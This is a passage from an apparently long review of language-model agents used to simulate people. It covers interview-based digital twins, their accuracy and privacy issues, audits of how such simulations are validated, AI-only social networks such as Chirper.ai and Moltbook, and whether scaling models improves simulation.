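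Much shorter interviews might work nearly as well. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript's questions and answers, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. But random deletion leaves a little of every subject, so this result does not show that the first 24 minutes of an interview would be enough. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than a point, which suggests that the way people talked mattered little.

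The survey agents were given people's answers to questions related to the one being predicted, which a researcher asking a new question might not have. For example, an agent predicting someone's view of sex before marriage would have that person's view of sex between young teenagers. In a test with 100 of the GPT-4o agents, hiding the whole block of related questions lowered the survey agents' accuracy from 64 to 60 per cent, while the interview agents scored 64 per cent.

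Decision trees, a conventional statistical method, can also rival agents at lower cost when other people have already answered the question. Park and colleagues trained them on participants' survey answers and demographics. The trees correctly predicted 72.6 per cent of held-out people's answers, about the same as the best prompted agents. With only 200 people's answers to learn from, they still reached 69.8 per cent. Agents are therefore most useful for questions that nobody has asked yet.

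### Personality, money and experiments

The second test was the Big Five, a personality questionnaire that scores people from 1 to 5 on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The interview agents' scores were off by 0.57 points on average. Agents given demographics were off by 0.65, the same as if they had given everyone the average score. People who retook the test differed from their first scores by 0.30.

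Interviews did not help agents predict people's choices in economic games played for real money. In the dictator game, for example, a participant divides $5 with a stranger who has no say. With each game's choices rescaled from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.285 for agents with interviews, 0.274 for agents with demographics, and 0.28 for guessing the average. People's own choices shifted by 0.21 over two weeks. No participant said in the interview how they would play, and the agents' average choices, with or without interviews, were closer than people's to the choices that would earn the most.

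Finally, the participants and their agents took part in five published experiments. Four produced a clear effect in people and one did not, and the interview agents reproduced that pattern. But they exaggerated the effects, as these standardised sizes (Cohen's *d*) show:

| What the experiment varied | People | Interview agents |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a carer harmed patients on purpose | 0.41 | 0.93 |
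| Whether a coin flip or a person denied a bonus | 0.37 | 2.84 |
| Whether people recalled stepping into friends' conflict | 0.90 | 4.70 |
| Whether a potential victim had a name and a personality | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| How much power a worker had over a client | 0.33 | 1.73 |

The exaggeration matters when researchers use agents to plan a study. They would need 145 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of power, but the interview agents' results would lead them to recruit only seven in each.

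An earlier version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.98 between the GPT-4o agents' effect sizes and people's. Park and colleagues later found that their program had divided by the wrong quantity in one experiment, which made that experiment's effect look about 23 times too large. The corrected correlation is 0.68. For the Opus 5.5 interview agents it is 0.91, but with only five experiments the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.14 to 0.99. The experiments were published between 2015 and 2017, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them.

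### Digital twins: good averages, weak differences

Researchers often call an agent based on a particular person a digital twin. Many tests of such twins use *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of answers from more than 2,000 Americans, each of whom answered over 500 questions. The questions cover personality, classic experiments on biased judgement and a pricing study. When participants repeated 17 of the tasks, their average agreement with their earlier answers was 81.7 per cent, with partial credit for close answers.

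The Columbia mega-study, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), gave the twins and their human counterparts 19 new studies, all registered in advance. It measured success in two ways. One was accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between person and twin) / (range of the scale)

The other was the correlation across people, which is high if people who give higher answers have twins who also give higher answers. A set of twins can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other. Suppose four people rate a product 3, 4, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

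| Twins' answers | Average gap | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.5 | 87.5% | None, since the twins never differ |
| 2, 3, 3, 4 | 1 | 75% | 1 |

The first set of twins scores higher on accuracy, but its answers don't distinguish fans from critics. The second set ranks everyone correctly, although its answers are always one point too low. When most people give similar answers, a twin can score well on accuracy just by answering near the middle.

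Correlations can mislead too, because there are two kinds. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates the correlation across people on one question from the correlation across one person's answers to many questions. The second can be high simply because most people share a pattern, such as scoring higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism. Park and colleagues report both kinds for their interview agents:

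| Correlation with people's answers | Interview agents | People two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five, across each person's five traits | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Big Five, across people on the same trait | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Games, across each person's five choices | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Games, across people in the same game | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The 0.83 appears in the paper's main text and the 0.56 in the supplement. The lower figures are the relevant ones for identifying which people are more extraverted or more generous. In the games, the agents' choices barely distinguished generous people from selfish ones.

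The mega-study also found that twins can resemble a generic respondent or a demographic stereotype more than the person they represent. Park and colleagues found the same in their weaker agents. Agents given demographics agreed with an agent given no information about the person 75 per cent of the time, but with the person only 61 per cent of the time. Adding both the interview and the survey answers reversed this, with agreement at 64 per cent with the uninformed agent and 73 per cent with the person.

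The agents built from interviews still showed some of the exaggerated partisanship that Michailidis and colleagues found on their simulated platform. Across 92 questions on political and social issues, the average strength of the correlation between answers and ideology was 0.26 for people, 0.57 for agents given demographics and 0.43 for agents given interviews. The interview agents were also too consistent, giving the same answer 96 per cent of the time when asked twice.

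How much correlation a twin needs depends on its use. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) considers studies that combine twins with real respondents and argues that a twin must predict enough of the variation between people to justify its cost. In the standard calculation for such combinations, *n* people and an unlimited supply of twins can at best reduce the variance of an estimated average to

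(σ² / *n*) × (1 − ρ²)

where σ² is the variance of people's answers and ρ is the correlation between people and their twins. With the Big Five's 0.56, about 690 people plus twins would be as informative as 1,000 people alone. With the games' 0.11, the study would still need 988. These savings also leave out the cost of building the twins in the first place.

### Simile

Park started a company based on the idea, Simile, with two of the study's co-authors, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein. It raised $100 million in February 2026. In July it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). Companies ask its "agentic twins" questions instead of doing real market research.

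The article *AI公司Simile五个月估值达20亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that the investment firm Greenoaks led the July round and that Simile wants to simulate all eight billion people on Earth. The article describes CVS Health Ventures, the investment arm of an American healthcare company, as both an investor and a major customer. Because CVS Health Ventures owns part of Simile, its use of the product is weaker evidence of the product's value than an independent customer's would be.

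The interview study supports the general method, but it does not test Simile's product. The participants agreed only to academic use, so the company cannot sell access to their agents and has to build its own from other data. Park and colleagues disclose their ties to Simile and say they designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed. They also published unfavorable results, including the failure on the games.

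A company buying such a service should ask how accurately the twins answered questions about unfamiliar products, compared with always guessing the most common answer. If it wants to know which customers will buy, it also needs the correlation across people. Neither measure can be calculated from a single normalised accuracy figure.

### Consent, privacy and replacing respondents

A two-hour life story is hard to make anonymous. Participants talked about illnesses, debts, drug use and trouble with the law, and a neighbour could still recognise many of these details after the names were replaced. Park and colleagues spent more than six months developing the consent procedure with their university's ethics board. They warned participants that complete anonymity was difficult and that later models might make it possible to infer more from the same words. Participants can withdraw, and the researchers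 promise to do their best to honour removal requests for 25 years.

The researchers have published their code and let academics apply for access to the survey answers, but they have not released the interviews or the agents built from them. Withholding these makes the results harder to check, but it is reasonable because it protects the participants.

Agents can also answer questions that the person never agreed to answer. If someone called themselves "very liberal or progressive" in the interview, the model can infer their view on the death penalty. This is an intrusion if the inference is right, and it attributes to them an opinion they do not hold if it is wrong, as about 30 per cent of the agents' answers are. Agreeing to an interview is therefore a much smaller step than agreeing to an agent that strangers can question indefinitely.

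The main argument for using agents in place of respondents is cost. In the second round, participants earned $30 for 258 answers, or about 12 cents each, while an interview agent's answer costs about 0.3 cents. But the first round, which included the interview, cost $60 per person. Even if an agent's answers were as good as a person's, it would have to answer about 530 questions to recover that $60.

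Older surveys are even cheaper, and sometimes more accurate. Park and colleagues compared the sample's answers to 132 questions with the public results of the 2022 General Social Survey. The survey's distributions differed from the sample's by an average of 7 percentage points (total variation distance), compared with 12.5 for the interview agents and 11 for agents that also had survey answers. A researcher who only wants to know how opinion divides on a familiar question would do better to look up existing survey results.

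Gaps in the sample can also affect the agents. People without a high school diploma made up 2 per cent of participants, against a target of 11 per cent. More than a quarter of the people whom the recruitment firm invited back for the second round did not finish it, so they are missing from the main results. The researchers built agents for them anyway, and these were about 4 points less accurate. Among participants who did finish, the interview agents using GPT-4o were right 71 per cent of the time for those who were extremely liberal and 63 per cent for conservatives.

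Park and colleagues suggest using agents to explore questions and study designs before collecting human data. They do not claim that agents can or should replace people. Their suggestion seems right for a first draft of a questionnaire, where a misleading answer does little harm. Agents would be a poor basis for deciding what a community wants, because the people they represent least well would have no chance to correct them.

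## How the systems compare and how well they match people

Smallville's agents were fictional characters who interacted with each other all day. Each interview agent is prompted with a real person's life story, but it never interacts with other agents. The table compares these two systems with the four that came between them.

| | Smallville | RecAgent | Agent4Rec | S³ | OASIS | Interview agents |
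|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of profile | Paragraph by the researchers | Researchers, ChatGPT or user records | Real users' film ratings | Real accounts, with age, gender and job inferred | Real accounts, or generated from population statistics | Two-hour interviews |
| Memory | Everything, searched by recency, importance and relevance | Three stages, with forgetting | Films offered, watched and rated; satisfaction and fatigue | Highest-scoring posts | Posts seen and own actions | Whole transcript in the prompt |
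| Reflection | General conclusions | General conclusions | Check on satisfaction and fatigue | None | None | Expert notes, later dropped |
| Planning | Whole day, in steps of 5–15 minutes | None | None | None | None, only hourly chances of being online | None |
| Environment | Town | Film site and social network | Pages of four films | Follower network | Copy of X or Reddit | Questionnaires, games and experiments |
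| Number of agents | 25 | Up to 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,563 and 17,945 | 100 to 1 million | 1,052 |
| Standard of success | Judges' rankings | Judges; users' hidden films | Users' real films; ranking of recommenders | Users' real decisions; curves for a whole event | Real cascades; earlier experiments | The person's own answers |

Over time, agent profiles relied more on real data. Park and colleagues invented everyone in Smallville, while the agents in Agent4Rec and S³ and the interview agents are all based on real people. OASIS is a partial exception, because software generated the profiles of nearly all of its million agents.

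Only the first system used planning. Planning was expensive, and much of what it produced, such as meals and walks, would never appear in a social media platform's records. Researchers can check a simulation against those records, which is also a good reason to simulate a feed instead of a town.

The results in the last row are not on a common scale. OASIS's error of about 30 per cent is for the size and shape of cascades among users who had all taken part in the real ones, while the interview agents' normalised accuracy of 0.88 is for survey answers. No system in the table combines detailed profiles of real people, a shared environment and a test of what those people did in it. S³ comes closest, but it had only about a dozen posts per user.

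### How researchers check their simulations

In March 2025, Larooij and Törnberg searched for simulations in which several language-model agents interact and represent people. They selected 35 papers, including those on Smallville, RecAgent, S³ and OASIS. They left out the interview agents because these do not affect one another.

Fifteen of the 35 papers relied on subjective checks alone, and another seven used objective ones only as supporting evidence. In 12 papers, a main method was to have experts, crowdworkers or a language model judge the output. In 14, the researchers argued that their results resembled a well-known social pattern, such as an echo chamber. Comparison with data from people was a main method in only 12. (Some papers had more than one main method.)

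Yu and colleagues tested their cheaper version of Smallville by asking GPT-4 to judge whether answers came from a human or an AI. This is an odd way to find out whether a system resembles a person, since the judge is also a language model. Some researchers defend the practice by pointing out that language models judge about as well as people do. Larooij and Törnberg reply that this is a reason to doubt human judges.

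A check also has to suit the purpose of the simulation. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), the journal version of the review, sets a minimum standard under which researchers should test the outcome or mechanism they want to learn about, use data from people, and report several runs, if possible with different settings.

By this standard, Smallville's interviews are more useful to a game designer, who needs believable characters, than to a social scientist. Yang and colleagues tested OASIS's cascades against human data, with some repeated runs, but a good match on reposting is weak evidence that the agents' opinions harden as people's do. The interview agents meet the standard best, though only for the kinds of questions Park and colleagues asked.

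Most of the 35 papers rely on a single run, whereas Larooij and Törnberg ran their own simulated platform five times. They think none of the 35 varied its settings enough to show which ones drive the result, and they attribute this to the cost of language models.

One person classified all the papers, so a second reader might change the counts slightly. The counts also describe how researchers tested their simulations, and a badly tested simulation can still be accurate.

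Larooij and Törnberg's deeper objection is that researchers could trust an older agent-based model if it matched data closely or was as simple as Schelling's, while generative agents fall short on both. But they also give a good reason to keep trying. People notice social patterns, name them and change their behaviour in response, which the agents in Schelling's model cannot do. A language-model agent could at least react to reading about polarisation on its platform.

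### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* is named after six requirements for a valid simulation. It audits 576 simulations against them, drawn from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026.

| Principle | Requirement | Simulations that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have backgrounds, personalities, values or roles | 85.4% |
| Interaction | What one agent does reaches others | 92.6% |
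| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Prompts do not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Most models cannot tell what the study is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data from people | 36.1% |

Only 14 simulations met all six, and 91.1 per cent clearly broke at least one. The true figures are probably worse, because the percentages exclude simulations reported in too little detail, and researchers who omit their prompts may have something to hide. The figure for realism is close to Larooij and Törnberg's 12 papers out of 35, so testing against human data does not seem to have become much more common as the field grew.

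To test unawareness, the researchers gave each simulation's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to infer its purpose. The models succeeded 65.2 per cent of the time overall, but the rate varied widely by subject. They recognised about 84 per cent of the studies of games and social dilemmas, which include textbook cases such as the prisoner's dilemma, and about 70 per cent of those on opinions and the spread of information. The rate was 50.8 per cent in a pilot with 39 papers and older models. Part of the rise may come from the different papers, but newer models have also been trained on more social science.

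The finding that about half of the prompts steered the agents is less certain, because it relies on the same six models and they disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 flagged 72 per cent of the simulations for steering, and Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27 per cent. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with a human verdict averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Cohen's kappa). The models also tended to flag personality traits in a profile, which the human experts considered legitimate.

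A model may behave normally during a study even if it can name the study's purpose when asked. The researchers therefore reproduced five published simulations, then changed the parts that violated their principles.

| Simulation | Change | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news among 30 agents | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% believed it at the end | 33% |
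| Friends and enemies among three agents | Agents had to work out the others' relationships from conversation | 61% of groups "balanced" | 34% |
| Message passed along 15 agents | Removed an instruction to be accurate | Slow distortion | Faster distortion |
| Following the majority | Replaced a count of others' answers with a discussion | Odds of switching 1.54 times as high as in the new version | Fewer switches |
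| Growth of a friendship network | Hid each agent's number of friends and let agents chat first | A few very popular agents | Much the same |

The second row comes from balance theory, the idea that the enemy of my enemy becomes my friend. In the original version, agents often cited the theory by name in their reasoning. In the new version, an agent with two friends who disliked each other usually remarked on the problem and stayed friends with both.

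These cases show that a few words in a prompt can produce a supposedly spontaneous social pattern. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose five simulations that already broke the rules on steering or unawareness. In the second case they also replaced plus and minus labels with a program that scored the tone of the agents' descriptions, and this change in measurement may explain some of the fall from 61 to 34 per cent.

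The audit also doesn't show that the new versions are closer to human behaviour, because the reproductions mostly compare one simulation with another. People do follow majorities, so a weaker herd effect might be less accurate. The faster distortion in the message chain is probably more human, since messages also change quickly when people play the game of telephone.

As one remedy, the researchers suggest using models trained only on old texts, such as Talkie-13B, whose training text stops around 1930. Such a model could not have read about a social experiment from the 1950s. It would not know about social media either, so it could not be used for most of the simulations in the table.

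Other proposals focus on reporting. Ye and colleagues group the design choices that could affect a result into eight categories and want researchers to fill in an "audit card" for each scientific claim. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) adds that the strictness of an audit should depend on the claim, the stakes and how open-ended the simulation is. That seems sensible, since a designer looking for ideas needs much less assurance than a government choosing a policy.

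### Social networks without human members

Chirper.ai is a commercial site that resembles X, except that language-model agents write the posts. A person creates an agent with a short description. The agent writes its own backstory, then posts, comments and follows others. *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared Chirper.ai with Mastodon, a similar network for people.

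They collected about 1.5 million posts and 6.3 million comments from 65,856 agents, which together make up the "7.7 million posts" in the paper's summary. They also took 16.1 million posts from 2024 from Mastodon's largest server. The summary gives the number of Mastodon users as over 117,000, but the description of the data gives it as 177,355. The larger number is probably right, because only it matches the reported share of bots (6,348 accounts, or 3.58 per cent).

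The agents' posts look different on the surface:

| | Chirper.ai | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of posts with up to 80 tokens | 42 tokens | 30 tokens (people) |
| Posts and comments with emojis | 23.2% | 3.3% |
| Posts and comments that mention another account | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Average share of a user's posts that reveal personal details | 42% | 23% (people) |

Zhu and colleagues checked 232,858 mentions of accounts outside their data and found that 99.83 per cent of those accounts did not exist. The paper's introduction gives this figure as the share of all mentions, which looks like a mistake. About 2.4 million posts and comments contained a mention, so most mentions may well have pointed to real accounts.

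Despite these differences, seven standard methods for detecting AI-written text did badly at separating the agents' posts from people's. None scored above 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The methods used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to measure how predictable the wording is. Counting emojis and mentions might have worked better.

Harassment made up 1.5 per cent of what the agents wrote, nearly four times the rate among Mastodon's bots. Zhu and colleagues stress that agents with harmless descriptions became abusive too, and wrote 44 per cent of the harassing posts. But these were about 85 per cent of all agents. By these figures, agents with abusive descriptions wrote on average about seven times as many harassing posts as the others, so the creators' wording mattered a great deal.

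On average, 16.7 per cent of the comments under an abusive post were also abusive, compared with 2 per cent under other posts. Zhu and colleagues also report that abusive posts drew more comments, but only by 0.7 per cent. This difference is statistically significant because there were millions of comments, but it has no practical importance.

The follower network on Chirper.ai was well connected but loosely knit. About 76 per cent of agents could reach one another by moving along links from follower to followed. The average clustering coefficient, which measures how often an agent's contacts are also linked to each other, was only 0.095. Agents that often posted abuse tended to be more central and had more followers. These figures cover only Chirper.ai, so they do not show how its network differs from human ones.

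In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy examined a year of Chirper.ai data, with 32,000 agents and 7 million posts, for homophily, the tendency to connect with similar others, and social influence. They found both patterns, which are also known from human networks. As with the friendship paradox, this kind of match is easy to obtain. An agent that searches for posts on its favourite topic will tend to find and follow agents with the same interest.

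The comparison with Mastodon has other limits. Zhu and colleagues began with agents that the site recommended, partly by popularity, and followed links from there, so quiet agents are probably under-represented. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) collected basic data on more than 140 million posts from a single year, which suggests that the other studies cover only a small part of the site. Creators can also direct their agents to comment on particular posts. Most importantly, nobody designed these agents to represent the people on Mastodon. The study shows how language models given little guidance behave on a social network. OASIS or S³ might match people more closely because their agents have real users' profiles.

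Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and drew far more attention. Reports at the time said its agents had founded governments, token economies and a religion. The agents interacted much less than these reports suggest. *Interaction Theater* (2026) analysed 800,730 posts and 3.5 million comments from the first three weeks, and found that 95 per cent of comments answered the original post and only 5 per cent answered another comment.

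*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) covers a longer period and contains about nine times as many agents that posted as agents that commented. Agents replying to their own posts wrote 14.6 per cent of the comments, and accounts classed as bots wrote another 18.6 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, a separate study found no sign that agents changed their behaviour through contact with others, and called the site "socially hollow".

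Moltbook is poor evidence about either agents or people, though. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled its claimed 1.5 million agents, and a flaw let people post as any agent, so people may have written some of the most striking posts. The lack of replies may also come from the software, since an agent that visits on a schedule and reads only the top of a page has little chance to hold a conversation. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that a large number of agents and posts amounts to a society.

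### Will larger models close the gap?

Many of the systems in the table ran on models that are now old and weak, so stronger models may fix some of their failures without any change in design. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on three prediction tasks. The first was how particular groups, such as rural women of a certain age and education in one country, answered the World Values Survey. The second was people's next choice in psychology experiments. The third was Americans' answers to a 2019 survey, predicted from what the same people had said in earlier waves going back to 1986.

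They began with 85 models that differed in size and in the amount of computing used to train them, but shared a design and a source of training text. In such experiments, the error *L* usually falls with computing *C* along a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log *L* ≈ α + β log *C*

where β is negative. Computing explained 97 per cent of the variation in error for the experiments, 88 per cent for the long-running survey and 85 per cent for the World Values Survey. This is a striking result, because nobody had trained the models to simulate people. They got better at it just by getting better at predicting web text.

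The 85 models were small, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 public models with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used these to estimate how much more computing a given improvement would take.

| Task | Best result so far | Target | Extra computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game of choosing between options with unknown payoffs | 72% right | 90% | About 40 times |
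| Opinions in Myanmar | Divergence of 0.48 | About 0 | 83 times |
| Americans' answers in 2019 | 65% right | 70% | Over 1,000 times |

The estimate for Myanmar is too optimistic because it assumes that the divergence falls by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in computing until it reaches zero. Under the formula above, the divergence never reaches zero, and if β is −0.25, 83 times the computing would cut it only to about 0.16.

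Progress also depends on which people the model simulates. Models with higher scores on general tests were better at simulating Canadians, and the scores explained 60 per cent of the variation in performance, compared with only 6 per cent for Pakistanis. The link was stronger for places whose cities appear more often in the training text, so general improvements in language models may do little for simulations of people who rarely appear on the web.

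For about a third of the psychology experiments, Ziems and colleagues do not expect scale alone to help. These include experiments on attitudes to risk, on how people forget one task while learning another, and on how they apply a lesson from one choice to a related one. The researchers trained models of different sizes directly on data from five of the hardest experiments, and larger models did significantly better on only one. A simulation has to reproduce human weaknesses, and larger models lack many of them.

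The interview agents fit this pattern, since a newer model improved their survey answers but they still failed on the economic games.

### Better agents or better environments

On the optimistic view, the language model is the main obstacle and is improving regardless. Models appear to predict people better as their general ability grows, at least for well-documented populations, and the gains follow a regular curve. An elaborate memory or reflection module built for GPT-3.5 may then be wasted effort, as the interview agents' expert notes turned out to be. Ziems and colleagues advise researchers who study well-represented populations to invest in simulated surveys now, for example for pilot studies.

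Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that better imitation of individuals would leave two problems unsolved. One is that an agent can sound like a person while deciding for different reasons. Many ways of deciding would produce the same plausible words, and a model can substitute a stereotype for the person's actual reasoning. This does little harm while conditions stay the same, but researchers run simulations to find out what happens when something changes. If one customer rejects a product for its price and another for its smell, a discount will win back only the first. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) found in a small study of sunscreen buyers that the simulated reasons were fluent and plausible but did not match people's.

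The other problem is that much of social life depends on the environment. Moderation, prices, voting rules and rankings determine what people see and can do. If a platform slows the spread of false stories, a simulation with a realistic feed can reproduce this by showing them to fewer agents. A simulation that consists only of agents exchanging messages would need a prompt stating that false stories now spread less, and the result would reflect the model's predictions about the policy's effects. Li and Tao therefore want simulations to specify who sees what, who acts when, and how each action changes the world.

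In earlier experiments, changing the feed gave very different results even when the agents stayed the same. Larooij and Törnberg tested a newest-first feed, and OASIS was run without its recommender. The agents also matter, since Michailidis and colleagues reduced the division between parties just by shortening the profiles.

Small errors in individual behaviour can also grow in a group. Suppose each person who shares a post leads *R* others to share it on average. If *R* is below 1, the expected number of sharers is

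1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

The size of the cascade is 5 when *R* = 0.8 and 10 when *R* = 0.9. Agents that share an eighth more often than people do would therefore double it.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Ziems and colleagues tested one simulated person at a time on multiple-choice questions, leaving groups of interacting agents to future work. They also used models that had not yet been trained as chatbots, because that training makes answers less varied. Most of the systems in the table run on chatbots. Waiting for better models is therefore a reasonable strategy for surveys in countries that the training text covers well. Li and Tao have the stronger case on questions about platforms, because even perfect agents would give the wrong answer if the feed connected them wrongly.

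A direct test would be to interview the members of a real online forum, build agents from the transcripts and run them on a copy of the forum. Researchers could then test larger models and an improved feed separately to see which brings the simulated replies and friendships closer to the real ones.
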